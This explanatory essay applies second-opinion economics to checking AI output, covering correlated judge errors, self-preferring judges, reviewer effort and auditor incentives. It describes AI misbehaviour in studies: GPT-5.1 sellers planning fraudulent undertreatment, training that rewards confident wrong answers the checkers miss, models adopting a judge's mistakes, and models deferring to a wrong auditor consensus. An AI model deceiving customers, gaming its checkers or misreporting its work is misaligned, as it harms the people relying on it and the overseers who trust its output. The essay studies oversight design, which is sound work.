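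Diagnoses can differ even when the first doctor has nothing to gain from exaggerating. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the first and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. According to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*, the final diagnosis was completely different from the first for 21% of patients, clarified or refined it for 66%, and confirmed it for 12%.

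These clinicians were asking for help and had no sale to defend, so the 21% is not evidence of fraud. It also does not apply to patients in general, because clinicians tend to refer the cases that puzzle them. James Naessens, who led the study, made a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*. Calling these patients misdiagnosed, as the headline does, also assumes that the second diagnosis was right whenever the two differed. This is plausible when a specialist has done further tests, but comparing the two diagnoses does not establish it.

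### When the second doctor sees the first diagnosis

Some disagreement between experts comes from individual experts being inconsistent. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study of 187 American pathologists who examined samples of moles and melanomas. Different pathologists agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but individual pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 67% of the time. Much of the disagreement between two pathologists might therefore have arisen even if one of them had examined the same sample twice.

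Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) allowed for this inconsistency when they tested whether a first diagnosis sways the second, in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. They had 149 specialists in skin pathology each examine 18 samples, and then examine them again at least a year later. The specialists did not know that they had seen the samples before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*. The second time, for a random selection of the samples, they also saw another specialist's real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. For the other samples, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

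Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as those who saw none. Seeing a less severe diagnosis made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some specialists switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

In the surgical records too, a second surgeon who knew that a colleague had recommended an operation may have been more inclined to approve it. Two surgeons who judged the case separately might therefore disagree more than 17% of the time.

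Separate examinations do not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of organizing second opinions on 240 skin samples. Errors were least common when specialists examined every sample and every sample got a second opinion, and most common when all reviewers were general pathologists. But even specialists' second opinions did not substantially reduce errors, and no strategy did much to resolve the variation in diagnoses of early melanoma.

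The computer shops showed no sign of being swayed by an earlier diagnosis. When customers said that another shop had found the computer irreparable, 79% of shops repaired it anyway, slightly more than when customers mentioned no diagnosis. The samples were small, but the shops may have differed from pathologists because a technician who replaces the memory can see at once whether the computer starts, while a pathologist who doubts a colleague's diagnosis has no such test.

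## What the models imply for AI systems checked by several reviewers

People who use AI systems can be in the same position as the computer technicians or the pathologists. They can tell that a program is faulty when it crashes, but a summary that leaves out something important can look as good to them as a complete one.

Suppose a company has an AI system summarize its supplier contracts. The managers who use the summaries do not read the contracts, so they cannot tell when a summary omits a penalty clause. They can pay to have another AI model, a lawyer or an outside auditor check the summaries. They face a similar problem to a laptop owner deciding whether to visit a second shop.

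Published work covers parts of this comparison. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses language models as the sellers and buyers of a credence good. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes when some of them judge or train others. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a reviewer should spend checking an AI draft. None of the three papers studies a customer who can go from one AI expert to another, so the table marks several links as inferences.

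| In the models | With AI systems | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The person or company that relies on the output but cannot judge it | Erlei and Meub, whose buyers were AI agents |
| Expert | The AI system that produces the output, and the company that trains it | Erlei and Meub for the system, inference for the company |
| Price gap | What a false claim of success earns, in training or in sales, compared with admitting failure | Inference |
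| Search cost | The fees, computing and staff time for one more check, including the time needed to settle disagreements | Lijo for the reviewer's time, inference for the rest |
| Liability | A duty to correct an error or pay for the harm it does | Erlei and Meub for AI sellers, inference for checkers |
| Independence of opinions | How rarely two checkers make the same mistake | Goel and colleagues |
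| Diagnostic effort | How much of the output a checker really examines | Lijo |

The comparison is weakest for the type of error, because an incomplete summary is more like undertreatment than overstatement. Most of the search models assume liability, which rules out undertreatment, so their estimates of how much experts lie do not apply here. The model by Xu and colleagues fits better because it does not assume liability. In that model, lower search costs reduced overstatement far more than undertreatment. Overtreatment is also possible, since a provider that bills for each word its system processes earns more when the system does needless work.

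### When being caught changes the system

Suppose 20% of the summaries omit an important clause, and a checker catches 80% of these omissions. If the staff correct whatever the checker finds, only 4% of the summaries that reach the managers will be incomplete. But if nobody retrains the system, it will omit an important clause from 20% of next year's summaries too, because being caught doesn't deter it. A laptop shop, by contrast, loses money when customers leave and can decide to lie less.

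Checks can deter errors during training, when a developer adjusts a model to make highly rated answers more likely. Suppose the model sometimes cannot work out what a clause requires. It gets a reward of 0.4 for admitting this, while a confident wrong answer gets 1 if the checkers accept it and 0 if they reject it. Training favours confident wrong answers if the checkers accept more than 40% of them. Similarly, lying was profitable for the laptop shops when customers accepted more than half of the lies.

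A single checker that accepts half of the wrong answers would therefore train the model to give wrong answers. If the developer adds a second checker of the same quality and requires both to approve, the two together accept only 25% of wrong answers, provided their mistakes are independent. The model then earns more reward by admitting ignorance than by giving a wrong answer. But if the correlation between the checkers' mistakes is above 0.6, they together accept more than 40% of wrong answers, and the model still has an incentive to give them.

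Even a low average acceptance rate can be misleading if a few kinds of clause fool both checkers every time. Training discourages the wrong answers the checkers catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so the errors that remain are those the checkers are worst at finding. Having a lawyer read some of the contracts in full would help only if the lawyer's findings also affected the training.

Losing customers can also lead a developer to improve its next model, even if the present one never changes. This happens only if customers discover the errors and switch to another developer.

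### Language models as sellers

Changing a model's instructions or recent history can also change its behavior without any retraining. Erlei and Meub tested this in simulated markets, each with four sellers and four buyers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A minor repair cost the seller 2 and a major repair cost 6. Half the buyers needed a major repair. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market.

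The instructions gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness towards the buyer, or to maximize the combined payoff. In single-round markets with no legal protection, sellers without an objective always planned to do the minor repair and charge for the major one, as did those told to maximize their own payoff. They asked an average of 8 for the major repair. At that price, a buyer who expected this fraud would lose 3 on average, and no buyers bought. With liability, every buyer entered the market, although these sellers then overcharged.

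Verifiability worked less well than the theory predicts. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the minor repair and 9 for the major one, a markup of 3 on each. Equal markups should remove the motive to lie, but fraud was still widespread among these sellers, and no buyer visited them. Sellers with no objective charged 4 and 7, which made the minor repair more profitable. Every buyer visited them, even though a buyer who understood the markups would have expected to earn only 1. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers responded to low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

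When the markets ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers took part, but sellers with no objective still planned to undertreat almost every buyer with a major problem. Such plans were about six percentage points less common when buyers could recognize individual sellers across rounds. The effect may have been small because buyers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them, so the experiment does not show how sellers would respond to losing customers.

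The stated objective mattered much more. Sellers told to care about fairness or the combined payoff rarely undertreated, though the fairness group often overtreated and the combined-payoff group lost money on average. All these results come from one model from November 2025, whose instructions described the task as a game and asked it to find a strategy. It might behave differently when advising a real customer.

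In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran single-round markets that also included people. All-human markets were generally more efficient than those with AI sellers, because human sellers were more considerate and buyers trusted them more. In some markets, human sellers could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective, and many had it maximize the combined payoff. When buyers could see the objective, these sellers won customers from the selfish ones, and the markets became more efficient than those without AI. This improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden.

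Disclosing a model's objective could therefore partly replace a second opinion. But participants in the experiment could rely on the experimenter to report each model's objective truthfully. A real customer would need another checker to confirm that the disclosure was true.

Neither study tested second opinions, since buyers had to accept the treatment from the seller they chose. In the single-round markets without protection, a second opinion from another seller with no objective would have been useless, because all such sellers planned the same fraud. The laptop owners faced the same problem in the equilibrium where every shop says "board".

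### What agreement is worth when checkers share mistakes

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. In general, when each checker misses a share *q* and the correlation is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 40% of the errors that got past the first. Suppose one contract summary in ten is incomplete before any check, and checkers never reject a complete one. After one approval, 2.2% of the approved summaries are incomplete. After two approvals, 0.4% are incomplete if the misses are independent, and 1.3% if they are correlated.

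Checkers' misses can be correlated even when the checkers don't copy each other or cut back on effort. This happened to the allergy specialists when a standard test misled all the careful ones. Several studies have measured how much language models' misses overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed on a wrong answer more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

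A customer cannot always tell from the brands whether two models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than they would by chance, given their accuracy. The score is this excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess. Two models that each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 41% by chance. If they agreed on 70%, their score would be 0.29/0.59, or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Among 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

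A checker can also share mistakes with the system it checks. When Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others, each judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate rival 67%. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that marks from its own answers accepts an error it would have made itself and rejects a correct answer where it is mistaken. If a developer used such a judge in training, the model being trained could earn a higher reward by adopting the judge's mistakes.

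Newer studies ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the usual formula is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two responses. Its frontier judges, the most capable models, included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Its open-weight judges were smaller models that anyone can download.

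| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

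The ten open-weight judges were only five models, each given two sets of instructions. Their majority vote looks worse than it was because the calculation counts ties as errors.

Each additional judge helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size could be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible, because answers were marked against the choice of most of 100 people, who often disagreed.

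Kohli also found that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every task. But a customer can't identify that judge without the correct answers. The ranking may also change with the task. A Qwen model was the most accurate on one set of sentences and a Claude model on another.

The number of equivalent judges does not predict which panel will be right most often. The three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was the most accurate in the table. Combining them added little, since a single one was right 92% of the time and the majority 93%. The company in the example could get a good answer from one accurate checker, but to know which answers to doubt, it needs another checker that makes different mistakes.

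A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first one's can be much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between those of a frontier judge and an open-weight one. With error rates of 11% for frontier judges and 34% for open-weight ones, two frontier judges would both be wrong on 5.3% of items, and a mixed pair on 4.8%. But the mixed pair would disagree on 35% of items, compared with 11% for the frontier pair. If a lawyer had to settle each disagreement, most of the cost of using the cheap open-weight checker would be the lawyer's time.

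For large panels, even the average correlation can understate how often all the reviewers are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from their average correlation of 0.46. The statistical model would need a correlation of 0.88 to predict that many joint failures. Sixteen cases are few, but they suggest that there is a small group of questions on which adding checkers doesn't help.

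People's mistakes are also correlated, though perhaps less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A human checker is also less independent after consulting the same AI model.

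### Whether checkers take less care

The engineers in the shared-loss model checked less carefully because a colleague might catch what they missed. A direct test of this with AI output would tell some human or AI checkers that others will check the same item, then compare their care with that of checkers who weren't told. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, but two recent ones come close.

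Lijo had an AI model review AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose, though it tended to check either all the figures or none. When the instructions understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The instructions did not mention other checkers, but an earlier check also gives a reviewer reason to expect fewer errors. The experiment was small, with one model and explicit costs.

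Lijo's model shows what may follow. The longer a reviewer looks, the smaller the chance that an error remains, and the best plan is to stop when further checking costs more than it is likely to save. Let *a* be the average time needed to find an error, *R* the time needed to fix it and *L* the time lost later if it escapes. If reviewers know how common errors are, the share of drafts that leave with an error is then

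*a* / (*L* − *R*)

With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, this is 0.85%. The formula doesn't include the drafter's error rate. A better drafter shortens the review, but the same share of errors escapes until the drafter is good enough for the reviewer to stop checking.

The same reasoning applies when a company adds an automated check before the human one. Suppose 10% of the contract summaries still have an error after a first AI check. A lawyer who knows this should spend about 12.3 minutes on each, and 0.85% still have an error after the lawyer's review. The company then adds a second AI checker that misses 20% of errors in general. If the lawyer assumes the two AI checkers make independent mistakes, they will expect only 2% of the summaries to still be wrong and conclude that 4.3 minutes on each is enough.

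But if the AI checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, so 6% of the summaries are still wrong. The lawyer spends only 4.3 minutes on each summary, and about 2.5% of all summaries get through with errors. Adding the second checker roughly tripled this share because the lawyer trusted the check too much. If the lawyer had known the true error rate, the share would have stayed at 0.85%.

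Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists mistakenly treated AI predictions and their own information as independent. But they also gave the AI predictions too little weight, so this mistake does not always lead people to rely on AI too much. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

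The other experiment is closer to conformity than to relaxation. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models a task and a wrong answer that other AI auditors had supposedly agreed on. With two such auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never went along with the auditors. The models' written reasoning often contained the right answer even when the final response did not. In those cases, the models had reached the right answer and then deferred to the auditors, much as some pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis after seeing a colleague's. Shehata and Li nonetheless describe the effect as loafing.

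Hiding earlier verdicts can prevent conformity, but a reviewer who knows that others have already checked the work may still be less careful. To prevent that, each reviewer has to be held accountable for the errors it misses, as in the engineers' case. For an AI reviewer, this means using a record of those errors in its training or instructions, because a fixed model is not otherwise affected when another reviewer finds an error it missed.

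AI may also change who agrees to do the checking. In the theoretical model of *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), academic reviewers can decline a paper, review it properly or let an AI system do most of the work. Once AI is capable enough, some reviewers who would have declined instead accept and rely on the AI. The pool of reviewers grows but their average effort falls, and an editor who only counted reviews would miss the drop in effort.

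### Who pays the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers. A yearly audit can examine how a developer tests its systems and whether it keeps its safety commitments, but it cannot check every output. The public relies on the audit but cannot judge its quality, so the audit is itself a credence good. Its value depends on who pays the auditor and who is held responsible if the audit misses a problem.

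In the search models, the customer looks for another opinion and benefits from finding an honest expert. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do with their financial auditors, the seller does the searching instead. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious failing. If a developer can quietly consult three auditors whose misses are independent and publish the most favourable report, there is a 49% chance that at least one misses the failing. Additional opinions then make the published report less reliable. Requiring the developer to disclose every auditor it consults would remove the advantage of consulting several in private.

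Repeat business can also make an auditor less honest. In Fong and colleagues' model, experts stay honest to keep future customers, but an auditor may lose a developer's future business by reporting a problem. Suppose reporting a failing would lose the auditor $500,000 in future profit, and one concealed failing in ten is later discovered. The auditor gains by staying silent unless each discovery costs it more than $5 million in damages, penalties or lost business from other clients.

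A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. An auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a failing, and a much smaller penalty would be enough. But an auditor on a fixed fee, like the diagnostician who sold no repairs, earns as much for a careless audit as for a careful one, so the regulator would still need evidence of effort. It could have a second auditor repeat some of the audits without seeing the first report, and penalize the first auditor for missing what the second found.

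The developer's own staff must also answer for faults they miss. Like the engineers, the safety team may leave faults for the auditor to find unless the auditor's findings are public or carry a penalty. If the auditor searches the developer's records with the same AI models that the safety team uses, both may miss the same faults, regardless of who pays the auditor.
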